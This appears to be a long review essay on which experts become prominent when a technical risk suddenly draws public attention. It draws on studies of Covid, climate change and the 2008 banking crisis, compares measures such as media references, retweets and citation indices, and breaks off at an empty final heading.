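# Which experts gain public authority when a technical risk suddenly becomes salient

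## What an attention shock is and how expert visibility is measured

An attention shock is a sudden, large rise in public and media attention to a risk, usually set off by an event such as a reactor failure or a bank collapse. It raises the risk's salience, meaning how prominent the issue is in the public mind and the news at a given time. For years before a shock, most technical risks concern only a few hundred specialists. Then the subject fills the news within days, and a handful of the people who can explain it become household names while most of their colleagues stay unheard. Governments and households make large decisions on the word of people they had not heard of a month before, so it matters who those people are and whether they understand the risk. Most of the evidence comes from four episodes.

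In June 1988 James Hansen, a climate scientist who headed a NASA institute in New York, told a US Senate committee that global warming had already begun. The country was in a drought and a heatwave, and the testimony made news around the world.

On 15 September 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. Lending between banks froze, governments rescued financial institutions throughout that autumn, and economists explained mortgage securities on the evening news.

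On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. People far outside the evacuation zone wanted to know whether their water and food were safe, and nuclear engineers and radiation doctors had to answer in public.

Covid-19 entered the news in January 2020, when Chinese scientists identified a new coronavirus and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. By late March much of the world was under lockdown, and virologists and epidemiologists had become regular guests on television.

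### Why attention comes in bursts

Hansen had received press attention before his 1988 testimony. According to *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026), a history from the American Institute of Physics, the science writer Walter Sullivan persuaded his editors at the *New York Times* in 1981 to feature a story based on a scientific article Hansen had sent him, and the greenhouse effect reached the paper's front page for the first time. By 1984 coverage was falling again, although climate scientists were growing more worried.

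Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, called this rise and fall the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages. In the pre-problem stage, the problem exists and some experts are already alarmed, but the public is not. A dramatic event then brings "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", when people learn of the danger and expect society to fix it quickly. In the third stage, they realise how much it would take to fix it, and that the problem often comes from arrangements that benefit many of them. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and a newer issue enters the discovery stage. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes that governments set up at the peak usually survive.

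On this account, specialists are already alarmed before the shock, which mostly determines which of them gain public attention. Downs was writing about American domestic problems such as poverty and unemployment. He thought interest in these problems faded partly because most people did not suffer much from them. A pandemic fits this pattern badly, since almost everyone was at risk from Covid.

Downs also had no numbers, but Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, supplied some by coding 2,071 changes in the structure of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade; for the environment, two thirds of the changes fell in the 1970s and the first years of the 1980s. In five areas with data on both sides of the peak, activity averaged 66 per cent higher after the peak than before it. Government reorganisations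 are a rough measure of public attention, but the increase matters for experts because an agency created during one shock has a director whom reporters can call during the next.

Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, report that many later researchers criticized Downs for leaving the mechanism vague. The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, offered one by treating public attention as a scarce resource. News media, legislatures and other public arenas each have a "carrying capacity", a limit on how many problems they can deal with at once. Problems compete for attention in each arena and need a supply of drama to keep it. The arenas are linked by feedback, so a problem that gets into one is more likely to get into the others. A few problems become very prominent, some get moderate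 attention, and the overwhelming majority get hardly any.

Nisbet and Huge describe a potential attention shock that lost this competition. In September 2000, campaigners announced that a laboratory had found StarLink, a genetically modified maize approved only for animal feed, in supermarket taco shells. Kraft recalled the shells nationwide, other companies recalled millions of boxes, and press coverage of plant biotechnology in the United States hit a record. But a very close presidential race and then the disputed vote count in Florida dominated that autumn, and polls showed little change in public concern. Global warming did gain public attention in 1988. Ungar (1992), in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, argues that scientists' claims attracted little attention until they could be linked to a dramatic event, that summer's drought, and that the audience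 became less receptive as concern about the drought faded.

Hilgartner and Bosk's argument about problems extends easily to people. A news bulletin has room for one or two experts, and a reporter on deadline calls someone who answered last time, so each interview makes another more likely. Nisbet and Huge add that as an issue draws more attention, coverage passes from science and business writers to political and general reporters. This probably matters a good deal, because those reporters presumably have different contacts.

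### Visibility, trust and influence

Visibility is how often journalists quote or show an expert, and how often people mention or follow them. An expert has public authority when the public or decision makers believe them and defer to them, and visibility does not guarantee either.

During Covid, public trust in scientists and doctors did not make many of them prominent on Twitter. Gallagher, Doroshenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sustained Online Amplification of COVID-19 Elites in the United States*, ranked the accounts that American Twitter users amplified most on the pandemic. They cite survey evidence that Americans across the political spectrum trusted scientists and medical professionals more than elected officials or journalists. But few scientists and doctors appeared in the ranking, where Donald Trump came first and Joe Biden second.

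A retweet records that somebody passed a message on, which people do out of party loyalty or alarm as well as trust. Gallagher and colleagues call their top accounts "trusted" sources because they reason that users promote the voices they trust, but their own results make that hard to accept.

Influence on decisions is a third thing, and experts can seek it without being visible. According to AIP, most climate scientists of the early 1980s kept out of politics and, if pressed for advice, preferred to give it on government study panels. One spoke of "staying as anonymous as possible". Counting quotations or retweets would not capture any effect these scientists had.

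### What researchers count

Studies of news coverage usually count references. A reference is one passage that quotes or paraphrases a named person or body, and an expert's share is the fraction of all references that quote or paraphrase them. This is the most direct measure of who occupies the limited space. But it counts a passage that ridicules an expert the same as one that relies on them, and a line on page 14 the same as one under the headline. It also leaves out a scientist who spent an hour explaining the subject to the reporter off the record.

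Growth in attention compares an expert's coverage during the shock with a baseline from before it. Unlike a plain share of coverage, it can distinguish people who gained prominence from the shock from those who had been prominent for years. But it hides the size of the gain, since a small increase from a very low baseline produces a very large percentage.

Another measure is concentration, the share of all attention that goes to the top few. Drescher, Roosen and colleagues (2021), in *The Spread of COVID-19 Crisis Communication by German Public Authorities and Experts*, followed 39 Twitter accounts, 21 of authorities and 18 of individual experts, from January 2020 to mid-January 2021. Two experts and the Federal Ministry of Health received 70 per cent of roughly 775,000 retweets. That share is extreme, but it depends on the sample. Drescher and colleagues chose accounts that were already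 visible in the German Covid discussion, so the three accounts' share of all German retweets about Covid must have been smaller. Concentration also doesn't show what kind of people received the most attention.

Follower counts are easy to collect but can be misleading. In the German data, the experts had on average 1.3 times as many followers as the authorities, a difference that could be due to chance, yet their tweets drew seven times as many retweets each (216 against 31). The average is also skewed by one of the eighteen experts, who had 657,000 followers, more than a third of the group's total. Followers also accumulate over years, so the count reflects past fame more than current attention.

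Citation records measure scientific standing, meaning an expert's reputation among researchers in the relevant field. The usual summary is the h-index, the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. A researcher whose five papers have 90, 40, 12, 3 and 1 citations has an h-index of 3. Comparing the h-index with a measure of visibility is the standard way to test whether the most heard experts are also the most respected. The h-index favours long careers, runs higher in some fields than in others, and reflects little of the experience of someone who spent decades running a health agency or a reactor.

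### Two studies of Twitter in early 2020

The choice between these measures can determine which experts appear to gain authority. Two teams studied Twitter over the same five months of 2020 and reported main findings that seem to contradict each other.

*Experts and Authorities Receive Disproportionate Attention on Twitter During the COVID-19 Crisis* (Gligorić, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2020) measured growth in retweets and likes. The researchers sampled 14,200 accounts in ten languages, each of which had posted a Covid tweet with at least ten retweets or likes during one week in May. Paid annotators categorized the accounts using their self-descriptions. The researchers then collected all the accounts' posts since 1 January, on any subject, and compared each week's retweets and likes with those of the first two weeks of January.

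Engagement with healthcare accounts peaked at 319 per cent above that baseline, and with science accounts at 281 per cent. Government and politics accounts peaked higher, at 402 per cent, as did political supporters (individuals who identify with a movement), at 359. Sports reached only 55 per cent and religion 49, although religious accounts had increased their tweeting more than any other group. By the end of the period, engagement per tweet was about the same as in early January for health and science accounts, but still higher for political accounts.

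To identify the most prominent accounts, Gallagher and colleagues used a panel of about 1.5 million Twitter users whom earlier researchers had matched to US voter records. They collected the nearly 20 million Covid tweets that panel members posted between January and the start of June, and ranked every account the panel had retweeted, both by total retweets and by h-index. An account has an h-index of h if it has h Covid tweets with at least h retweets each. This measure favors accounts that people retweeted repeatedly, since a single viral tweet gives a score of 1 however far it spreads, while twenty tweets with twenty retweets each give a score of 20.

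The top 0.1 per cent of each ranking contained 813 accounts. Epidemiologists, public health officials and medical professionals made up about 3 per cent of these, or roughly two dozen accounts, in each ranking. Journalists and media outlets were the largest group, followed by political accounts.

An invented example shows how both findings can be right. In January a virologist gets 100 retweets a week, a news channel 50,000 and a senator 49,900. By late March the virologist gets 1,000, the channel 120,000 and the senator 129,000. The virologist ranks first by growth, because the virologist's weekly retweets have increased tenfold while the other two accounts' have increased about two and a half times. But the virologist still ranks last by volume, having added 900 retweets a week compared with the channel's 70,000, and having gone from 0.1 per cent to only 0.4 per cent of the three accounts'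 retweets.

The science category of Gligorić and colleagues included engineers, social scientists and graduate students, a much wider group than the health experts in the American study. Their sample was also limited to accounts that had done well in May, which probably inflates growth since January across all the categories. Gallagher and colleagues concede that looking only at the top 0.1 per cent of accounts may partly explain why health experts are so rare there. Whether their 3 per cent share is low also depends on how many of the ranked accounts they ran. If they ran 1 per cent, they were over-represented threefold. Level is still the better guide to who becomes a household name, because audiences get to know the people they come across often, while growth is more useful for measuring what the shock itself changed.

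### Five explanations of who rises

Researchers and commentators have offered five explanations for which experts gain public authority after a shock, and more than one can hold at once. Under the first, scientific standing, reporters and officials seek out the experts whom other researchers rate most highly. Under the second, official position, a shock raises the profile of office-holders, such as the head of a public health agency, who often have information that nobody else has yet. The third, media skill and earlier fame, favours people who can explain a hard subject briefly or already have an audience. Under the fourth, the discrediting of insiders, the public turns to outside critics when experts with ties to the bodies that run or regulate the risky activity seem to share the blame for the disaster. Under the fifth, political conflict, parties, companies and campaign groups promote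 the experts who suit them, including contrarians who publicly dispute what most researchers in the field believe.

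## Does scientific standing decide who is heard?

Leading researchers usually have little reason to give interviews, which take time away from research and seldom help a scientific career. They have much stronger reasons to come forward when a new disease is killing people and governments change policy every week. Many leading scientists did turn to Covid. According to *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* (2021), by a group that included the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis, more than one in six active, influential scientists across all fields published on the disease, a higher rate than among scientists in general.

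Journalists also have more reason to choose experts carefully, because a bad choice can mislead millions of people about an immediate danger. Few reporters can judge virology, so they have to go by credentials or ask someone who knows the field. Some organisations exist to help them. According to its *Our experts* page, Germany's Science Media Center looks for suitable scientists before a topic reaches the headlines. By March 2022 it had identified more than 3,000 and was working regularly with 1,000 of them.

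Scientific standing plausibly matters most when the stakes are high, because the best researchers are more willing to speak and journalists try harder to find them. Some indirect evidence supports this. *How COVID-19 affected academic publishing*, a 2025 study of 17 million papers, compared how often researchers cited an article with how much media attention it got. The correlation was 0.58 for journal articles on Covid, against 0.43 for articles from before the pandemic and 0.33 for articles on other subjects from 2020 to 2022. But the study measured attention to papers rather than to researchers, and press coverage may itself bring a paper citations.

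Older research on individual scientists found at most a weak link between scientific standing and press visibility. Rae Goodell's *The Visible Scientists* (1977) attributed prominence mostly to personal traits and political activity. R. G. Shepherd (1981) found that 69 per cent of the scientists quoted in American coverage of the marijuana controversy had never been cited on the subject in scientific journals. Sharon Dunwoody and Michael Ryan (1987) found that 61 per cent of scientists had given interviews on topics with little or no connection to their own research, and Tammy Boyce (2006) reached a similar conclusion. The marijuana controversy was not an emergency, so Shepherd's result is limited evidence about who gets quoted when attention to a risk rises suddenly.

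### Covid in the German press

In *Selected by expertise?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Attar and Lehmkuhl (2021) tested the idea on coverage of a risk that had suddenly become salient. Based on older studies, they expected the coverage to favour scientists with poor research records.

The researchers searched two national newspapers (*Die Welt* and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*), the news magazine *Der Spiegel* and the news agency dpa for articles on pandemics from 2004 to 2015 and the first half of 2020. They found 49,060, of which 44,615 were from 2020. From a sample of about 5 per cent, they selected 1,472 articles with a pandemic as the main topic and recorded every reference in them. About 1,200 of these dealt with Covid, and 271 with the bird flu of 2005–06, the swine flu of 2009 and similar scares.

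Science-related experts accounted for 16.6 per cent of the 2,845 references in the Covid coverage, compared with 50.2 per cent in coverage of the earlier outbreaks. Members of governments and their administrations accounted for 41 per cent of the Covid references and interest groups for about 25 per cent.

The biomedical experts whom reporters quoted on Covid had stronger research records than those quoted in the earlier articles. The 126 in the Covid articles had a mean h-index of 35 and a median of 32.5, compared with 19 and 13 for the 104 in the earlier articles. About a third of each group had no research record in virology or epidemiology. Many of these were probably practising doctors, who may know a great deal about treating patients without having published anything.

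Biomedical researchers publish and cite much more than they did in 2006, which would raise the h-index of the later group even if reporters' habits had stayed the same. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues' second measure partly corrects for this by comparing each expert's average citations per relevant paper with a benchmark, the average for all papers on the virology and epidemiology of infectious diseases. The Covid experts averaged 41 citations against a benchmark of 28. The earlier experts averaged 25 against a benchmark of 19, which counts only papers and citations up to 2009.

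The Covid experts were 46 per cent above the benchmark for their period, and the earlier experts were 32 per cent above theirs, a much smaller difference than the one between 35 and 19. This suggests that reporters already favoured well-cited researchers in the earlier outbreaks and did so somewhat more during Covid. A few very highly cited people also raise these averages. The median Covid expert had 29 citations per paper, close to the benchmark, although a few famous papers raise the benchmark in the same way.

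The authors warn that undersampling may explain part of the result. They recorded references in roughly one Covid article in 37, so a scientist who appeared in a single article had about a 3 per cent chance of entering the sample, while one who appeared in 100 had about a 93 per cent chance. For the earlier outbreaks they covered about one article in 16, so the sample missed fewer people who appeared only once. If frequently quoted scientists have better records than others, this would make the Covid experts as a whole look more eminent than they were. The authors consider their findings reliable only for scientists whom the four outlets quoted often.

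Of the 189 individual scientists in the Covid articles, 87 per cent appeared only once, compared with 70 per cent in the earlier sample, which means a wider range of voices. But the top 1 per cent of scientists also received a larger share of all references to scientists, 17 per cent compared with 6 per cent before.

One per cent of 189 is about two people, and the paper names Christian Drosten, a coronavirus researcher in Berlin, and Lothar Wieler, who headed the Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health agency. Seventeen per cent of the 282 references is about 48, or 24 each. In the smaller earlier sample, the top 1 per cent was probably a single person, with 6 per cent of the references. Attention at the very top probably became more concentrated, but the share per person rose from about 6 per cent to 8.5 per cent, and the comparison rests on three people.

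Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues think the Covid experts had strong scientific records mainly because the subject was important enough for high-ranking scientists to put real effort into speaking publicly. They suggest that the Science Media Center may also have helped, but they cannot tell from their data whether it did.

### Eight debates compared

The benchmark of 28 citations describes an average paper. A better test would compare the visible scientists with other researchers whom reporters could have called. Leidecker-Sandmann, Promies and Lehmkuhl (2025), in *Female expertise in public discourses*, made this comparison for eight German debates about health risks, using the same four news outlets. They identified 904 life scientists quoted in 4,860 articles from 1995 to 2020 and drew a random control sample of 2,400 researchers, 300 for each debate. Each researcher in the sample had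 been first or last author of at least one paper in the relevant field, and the paper had at least one author at a German institution.

They sorted the eight debates by how much of the coverage went to scientists, counting two flu outbreaks as one debate. Scientific experts had more than 40 per cent of all references in the science-centred debates, which were about Ebola, antibiotic resistance and flu. Their share was less than 20 per cent in the policy-centred debates, which were about the weedkiller glyphosate, the pollutants dioxin and nitrogen oxides, and the legalisation of marijuana. Covid formed a group of its own.

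The visible scientists had published more papers and had a higher h-index than the control sample in the science-centred debates and on Covid, but not in the policy-centred debates. Shepherd's old result on marijuana therefore looks more like an example of a debate mainly about what the government should do than an outlier.

In the Covid debate, individual scientists received only 776 of 6,382 references, about 12 per cent, which is as low as in the policy-centred debates. Yet the visible scientists still outranked their peers, so a large political presence does not by itself stop reporters from choosing eminent researchers. The reason may be the scale of the danger, or that nobody could discuss lockdowns without first asking how the virus spread, but it's hard to tell from one case of this kind.

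Another reason the policy-centred debates showed no difference is that some visible experts had few publications, which pulled down the average. About two thirds of these experts held posts such as head of a department, senior physician or head of a local health authority, and reporters presumably called many of them because of the post. When Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues compared only people in senior research roles, or only the more productive or more cited half of each group, the visible scientists were ahead across the debates as a whole.

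Scientific standing may also matter more to some reporters than to others. In an earlier study of antibiotic resistance, flu and Ebola, Lehmkuhl and Leidecker-Sandmann (2019) found that science desks chose significantly more reputable scientists than other desks did. If general reporters take over a story as attention grows, as Nisbet and Huge describe, standing should matter less during a shock. The Covid results suggest the opposite, so either science desks kept a large share of the coverage or other desks became more careful about whom they chose.

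These comparisons all concern the life sciences. According to the Science Media Center's *Guide Sociology*, science journalists have developed systematic ways of selecting sources in the natural and life sciences that do not transfer easily to the social sciences, where researchers still dispute the value of the h-index. A reporter looking for an eminent economist during a banking crisis may therefore have fewer ways to identify one.

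### Women among the visible experts

If reporters choose scientists by their standing, they will also reproduce whatever determines who gains standing. In the eight German debates, women made up 18 per cent of the visible life scientists but 31 per cent of the control sample. The gap shrank to between two and five percentage points when the comparison was limited to people in senior roles, the more productive half of each group, or the more cited half. Of these three smaller gaps, only the one among the more cited half was statistically significant.

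Once reporters had quoted a woman, they went back to her about as often as to a man (an average of 1.5 references for women and 1.6 for men). Male and female journalists chose women at similar rates. The authors conclude that journalism mostly reflects the hierarchy within science, where fewer women hold senior positions. They suspect women may also turn down more requests, and cite a survey of economists in which men were 11 percentage points more likely to give a substantive opinion on policy questions.

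I would not read the small remaining gap as proof that selection is fair, because seniority and citations may reflect earlier disadvantages, which adjusting for them would hide. Women may also have faced a higher standard in some debates. On Covid and in the policy-centred debates, visible women stood further above other women in their field than visible men stood above other men.

### Four countries and the top 2 per cent

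Ioannidis, Tezel and Jagsi (2021) reached a much less favourable verdict in *Overall and COVID-19-specific citation impact of highly visible COVID-19 media experts*, describing a "worrisome disconnect" between media expertise and scholarship. They looked up the citation records of prominent Covid experts on existing lists from four countries. The American list contains the 76 scientists who appeared in prime time on CNN, Fox News or MSNBC between 18 May and 19 June 2020. The Danish, Greek and Swiss lists came from news articles that ranked experts by media appearances.

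| Country | Visible experts | In the top 2% of their discipline by citations | With any Covid publication by August 2021 | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 76 | 23 | 37 | 18 |
| Denmark | 50 | 10 | 15 | 6 |
| Greece | 12 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Switzerland | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Most of the visible experts were outside the top 2 per cent, and about half of the Americans had still published nothing on Covid more than a year after explaining it on television. But if the networks had picked publishing scientists at random, only one or two of the 76 would have been in the top 2 per cent. In fact 23 were, or 30 per cent, about fifteen times the random rate. In Denmark the share was ten times the random rate. These figures are evidence that standing helps a great deal, although Ioannidis and colleagues present them as evidence that standing was lacking.

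Because of the cut-off, the data also cannot distinguish an expert in the top 3 per cent from one in the bottom 5 per cent, as the authors acknowledge. The two Swiss experts, Marcel Salathé and Christian Althaus, both miss the cut-off. Yet they ranked 3,839th and 3,819th for the impact of their Covid papers among more than 495,000 scientists worldwide, which puts both in the top 1 per cent.

In the United States, 55 scientists had a higher citation impact for their Covid work than any of the 76 television experts. Greece had 64 such scientists, Switzerland 56 and Denmark 5. Ten of the 55 in the United States were women. Searches of the CNN and Fox News websites found no videos naming any of these women, but found 272 naming Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known infectious disease expert, on one site and 32,400 on the other.

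This ranking is a rough guide to expertise. It counts anyone who wrote highly cited pieces about Covid, including journalists at medical journals. In *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature*, 30 of the 300 top-ranked authors were journalists or editors. One of the ten overlooked American women was an independent journalist, and Bill Gates ranked 212th in the world, ahead of Fauci. Fauci counts among the 55 because the networks showed clips of him during those five weeks but did not interview him in prime time. The citation counts also run to March 2021, so they include work that no television producer could have known about in May 2020.

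The American figures on women don't fit the authors' interpretation very well. Women were 24 per cent of the television experts and 18 per cent of the 55 higher-ranked authors. In Greece, by contrast, women were 17 per cent of the television experts and 34 per cent of the higher-ranked scientists.

Ioannidis and colleagues give sensible reasons why the most cited scientists might avoid the media. Frequent media work takes so much time that many excellent researchers could not combine it with their research. Hostility can also deter them. Ioannidis discloses that his own relatively few Covid interviews brought him hate mail and threats. An emergency also makes leading scientists' research more urgent and public appearances more unpleasant, which weakens the argument that high stakes bring them forward.

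### Climate scientists and contrarians

Covid coverage mostly drew on people with some claim to expertise. Climate coverage has also given much space to contrarians, many of whom have no research record on the subject. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, compared 386 contrarians with the 386 most cited authors in about 200,000 papers on climate change. The contrarians were speakers at conferences of the Heartland Institute, an American think tank; lead authors on a 2015 report that disputes mainstream climate science; and people profiled by DeSmog, a website that tracks climate disinformation. The researchers then counted how many articles named each person, using a collection of about 100,000 articles from 2000 to October 2016, nearly all in English.

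Only 224 of the contrarians had published anything in the set of climate papers, so the researchers also compared this group with the 224 most cited scientists.

| Group | Articles in all media | Articles in 30 mainstream outlets |
|---|---|---|
| 386 contrarians | 26,072 | 2,482 |
| 386 scientists | 17,530 | 2,463 |
| 224 contrarians with a climate publication | 16,670 | 1,619 |
| 224 most cited scientists | 15,896 | 2,235 |

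Across all media, climate contrarians appeared in 49 per cent more articles than climate scientists. In 30 mainstream outlets, such as the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and Fox News, the difference was less than 1 per cent. Among people with a climate publication, the scientists appeared in 38 per cent more articles than the contrarians in the mainstream outlets. Scientific standing therefore mattered somewhat in those outlets, but not much, since the same scientists had 7.6 times as many citations as the contrarians.

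The totals cannot show how much scientific standing adds to an expert's chance of being heard, because the two groups were selected differently. Citations were the only criterion for the scientists, who might never have spoken to a reporter. The contrarians, who included politicians and business people, were listed largely because they had spoken, written or campaigned in public. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2020), *Addendum*, clarifies that the study was not meant to show that the contrarians had higher media visibility or the scientists higher scientific authority, since both findings would be "tautological" given how the groups were selected.

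According to the addendum, a mention also counts whatever its tone, so an article that ridicules a contrarian adds to that person's visibility. Eight people qualified for both groups, some because similar names were confused and a few because they were highly cited researchers with contrarian associations. Petersen and colleagues left them among the contrarians, and moving them would hardly change the totals.

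Comparing groups of equal size is also a problem because there are tens of thousands of climate researchers and far fewer prominent contrarians. If there were a hundred times as many scientists as contrarians, a newspaper that quoted nine scientists for every contrarian would still quote the average contrarian more often than the average scientist. The equal totals in the mainstream outlets therefore do not mean that those outlets gave the two sides equal space.

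The difference between types of media is more informative because it compares coverage of the same people, whatever bias their selection introduced. The contrarians' lead was large across the whole collection, which includes many blogs and small websites, but almost disappeared in the mainstream outlets. This is consistent with editors applying some test of scientific credibility, or at least with blogs and partisan sites not applying one.

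### Passing the threshold and rising to the top

The findings of the German researchers and of Ioannidis and colleagues can both be true because they made different comparisons. The German researchers compared visible scientists with a control sample of ordinary researchers in their field and found that, on Covid, the visible scientists had better records. Ioannidis and colleagues compared visible scientists with the most cited researchers and found that most of the visible ones fell short.

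They can be true together if standing helps decide who gets on air at all, while something else decides who appears most often. Suppose that every scientist has a score from 1 to 5 for standing and another from 1 to 5 for media skill, and that all 25 combinations are equally common. Average standing is 3, and the two scores are unrelated. Now suppose that journalists use only scientists whose scores add up to 8 or more. Six combinations qualify:

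| Standing | Media skill |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 |

The average standing of these six is 26 divided by 6, or 4.33, so a comparison with a random control sample would correctly show that visible scientists have much higher standing than their peers. But within the six, standing and media skill have a correlation of -0.5. The selection creates this trade-off, which does not exist among scientists in general, because a scientist of middling standing qualifies only with excellent media skill, while a top researcher can qualify with less.

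If journalists then go back most often to those with the highest media skill, the most visible scientists are the three who score 5 for it. Their average standing is 4, which is higher than the average for scientists in general but lower than the average for all six visible scientists. The least visible of the six has the maximum score for standing. Two of the five combinations with top standing never qualify, because their media skill is too low. They correspond to the highly cited researchers whom Ioannidis and colleagues could not find on television.

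The numbers are invented, and a different threshold would give a different correlation. But the example implies that, among scientists who already appear in the news, those with higher standing should appear little or no more often than the rest. The German policy-centred debates do not fit the example well, because standing did not seem to help scientists much even in getting into the news.

Media skill is only one possible reason why some experts in the coverage rank above others, and availability is another. According to *When scientific experts come to be media stars*, a study of the Italian quality press in 2020 and 2021, journalists also choose experts because they are ready to give an interview, which does not guarantee the experts' quality. Official position may matter too. Søren Brostrøm, the director of the National Board of Health, was the most quoted expert in Denmark in 2020,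 with 9,324 mentions, or about 25 a day. Wieler, one of the two scientists at the top of the German coverage, also ran a national health agency.

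## The case for official position: the banking crisis and the first months of Covid

If official position decides who rises, almost anyone in Brostrøm's or Wieler's job would have become well known in 2020.

A reporter covering a sudden danger needs a statement within hours. An agency has a press office that can provide one, along with figures such as the number of confirmed infections. Officials also make the decisions, so what they say is news even if it turns out to be wrong. And the reporter can rely on an official's title instead of judging the official's competence. If a health agency's forecast is wrong, the newspaper has still accurately reported what the agency thinks, but it looks responsible for the mistake if the forecast came from a professor its reporter found in a university directory.

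Ordinary political coverage gives some idea of how much holding office adds to a person's media presence. Mike Berry (2013), in *Hard Evidence*, summarises research at Cardiff University on BBC reporting about immigration, the European Union and religion. In 2007, as opposition leader, David Cameron made 26 appearances, compared with 47 for the prime minister, Gordon Brown. In 2012, as prime minister, Cameron made 53, compared with 15 for the opposition leader, Ed Miliband. His share of the two leaders' appearances rose from 36 to 78 per cent. The job probably doesn't account for the whole rise, since Brown had only 64 per cent when he held it.

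### Indexing

Officials may also limit which other views get into the news. In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States*, the political scientist W. Lance Bennett (1990) proposed that journalists "index" the range of views in the news to the range in mainstream government debate. When senior politicians and officials disagree over a policy, reporters cover the dispute and quote outsiders on both sides, but when they agree, critics outside government get little space, however good their case. Bennett tested this on four years of *New York Times* coverage of American funding for the Contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. When opposition in Congress weakened in 1986, opposing views in the newspaper faded too, although polls still showed that most Americans opposed the funding.

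Reporters have practical reasons to work this way. Disagreements among officials are usually a good guide to what will happen next, and a reporter who quotes both the government and the opposition is hard to accuse of bias.

Indexing is mainly a claim about which opinions get into the news, so an independent economist could appear every night without contradicting it, as long as some senior politician was saying much the same thing. For an outside expert with an unusual view, the best route into the news would be to persuade a faction inside government.

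### Who explained the banking crisis

After Lehman Brothers collapsed, the financial industry supplied many of the people who explained the collapse to the public. Berry (2013), in *The Today programme and the banking crisis*, examined whom BBC Radio 4's main morning news programme interviewed about the banks in roughly the six weeks from 15 September 2008. Sources from the City of London, Britain's financial industry, dominated the coverage, though politicians, regulators, academics and business representatives also appeared. Treasure Islands' *Is the BBC afraid of the City of London?* (2013), a blog post that quotes the article at length, reports that a trade union leader appeared only once, or 0.4 per cent of the total. That implies about 250 appearances in all.

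Berry thinks the count understates the City's presence, because many of the people in the other categories had close links with it too.

The range narrowed further during the British bank rescue. According to *Hard Evidence*, stockbrokers, investment bankers, hedge fund managers and other City voices almost completely dominated the programme's interviews in the fortnight from 6 October. They overwhelmingly supported the government's plan to buy large stakes in the banks. Treasure Islands notes that nobody on the programme discussed full nationalisation as an alternative, and that some of the programme's journalists described political involvement in the banks as "meddling". Yet full nationalisation was not a fringe idea. Vince Cable, business secretary in the coalition government that took office in 2010, later called the failure to fully nationalise the Royal Bank of Scotland "the worst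 of all worlds".

In an interview with Ian Sinclair, *The BBC and the financial crisis*, Berry gave an example from 13 October, the day the government finalised the rescue. For one discussion the BBC paired Sir George Cox, whom a BBC journalist introduced as a free-market liberal from the Institute of Directors, with Patrick Minford, "one of Mrs Thatcher's chief economist supporters". Berry also found no discussion of a tax on financial transactions or of limits on officials moving between regulators and banks, though several City guests warned against too much regulation.

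These guests held no public office, so the study supports the case for official position only if "position" includes a senior job in the industry concerned. In that wider sense the evidence is fairly strong, because people from the industry at fault remained its main interpreters during the weeks when taxpayers were rescuing it.

Central bankers and regulators probably had to say little to journalists, because a frank remark from one of them about a weak bank could start a run on it, while a City analyst could talk freely. Journalists say that City sources, unlike academic economists, are always available, follow the latest events and can make a point briefly. Berry told Sinclair that these are valid reasons, but that journalists have also absorbed strong assumptions about who is qualified to speak on finance. A researcher writing for openDemocracy quotes an interviewee who said more bluntly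 that the national financial press "are written for the City by the City".

Berry's categories are too broad to support his claim that the programme handed the debate to those "who had caused the crisis". They group an investment banker whose firm sold bad mortgage securities with a stockbroker or fund manager who may have lost money on them. Still, most of these people had a stake in the rescue, whatever their part in the crash.

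Indexing explains the narrow range of opinion quite well. According to Berry, the BBC tends to reproduce the range of views at Westminster, and by 1997 the Labour party had stopped arguing for an interventionist state. Neither main party wanted permanent state banks in 2008, so a BBC editor could leave the idea out without seeming to favour either. But editors seem to have had a good deal of choice, since the *Guardian* also reported on Westminster and did cover serious reforms of finance, while *Today* carried less criticism of the industry than any national newspaper.

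### How critical the coverage of banks was

One objection is that banks suffered years of hostile headlines, no matter who explained the crisis. Picard, Selva and Bironzo tested this in *Media Coverage of Banking and Financial News* (2014), using coverage from 2007 to 2013 in newspapers from Britain, France, Germany and Italy and in four international titles. They worked with PRIME Research, a company that analyses media coverage for the public relations industry. The study covered 140,000 articles, according to the Reuters Institute's *Study finds claims of media 'banker bashing' are exaggerated* (2014).

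Over the seven years, 25 per cent of the coverage was negative, 24 per cent positive and 48 per cent neutral. The negative share rose from 17 per cent in 2007 to 27 per cent in 2008, which is less than one might expect for the year Lehman failed. The coders also counted bad news, such as a fall in profits, as negative, so criticism of banks must have made up less than a quarter of the coverage.

Picard and colleagues also recorded where the content came from. Journalists supplied about two thirds. Of the rest, banks supplied 52 per cent, analysts and other experts 18 per cent, and politicians and public authorities only 10 per cent. The banks' share fell from 62 per cent in 2007 to 47 per cent in 2013. Banks supplied more content during the worst periods, but their share fell because other groups also supplied more.

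These figures don't show that banks interpreted the crisis for readers. Listed companies have to announce their results, and a report of a bank's losses counts as content from the bank. Most of the newspapers were also financial titles or papers with large business sections, which are likely to carry a lot of company news. The radio interviews are better evidence of who gained public authority, although they come from a single programme.

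The tone also varied by country, which is weak evidence that reporters go easier on sources they know. In early 2009, when the Royal Bank of Scotland announced the largest loss in British history, British and international newspapers were the most positive about banking in the sample, and the Italian and German press the most negative. Picard and colleagues suggest that close contact between reporters and their national banks and governments softened the tone. But in early 2008, when the British government nationalised the bank Northern Rock, the British press was among the most negative.

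### Television news in three countries

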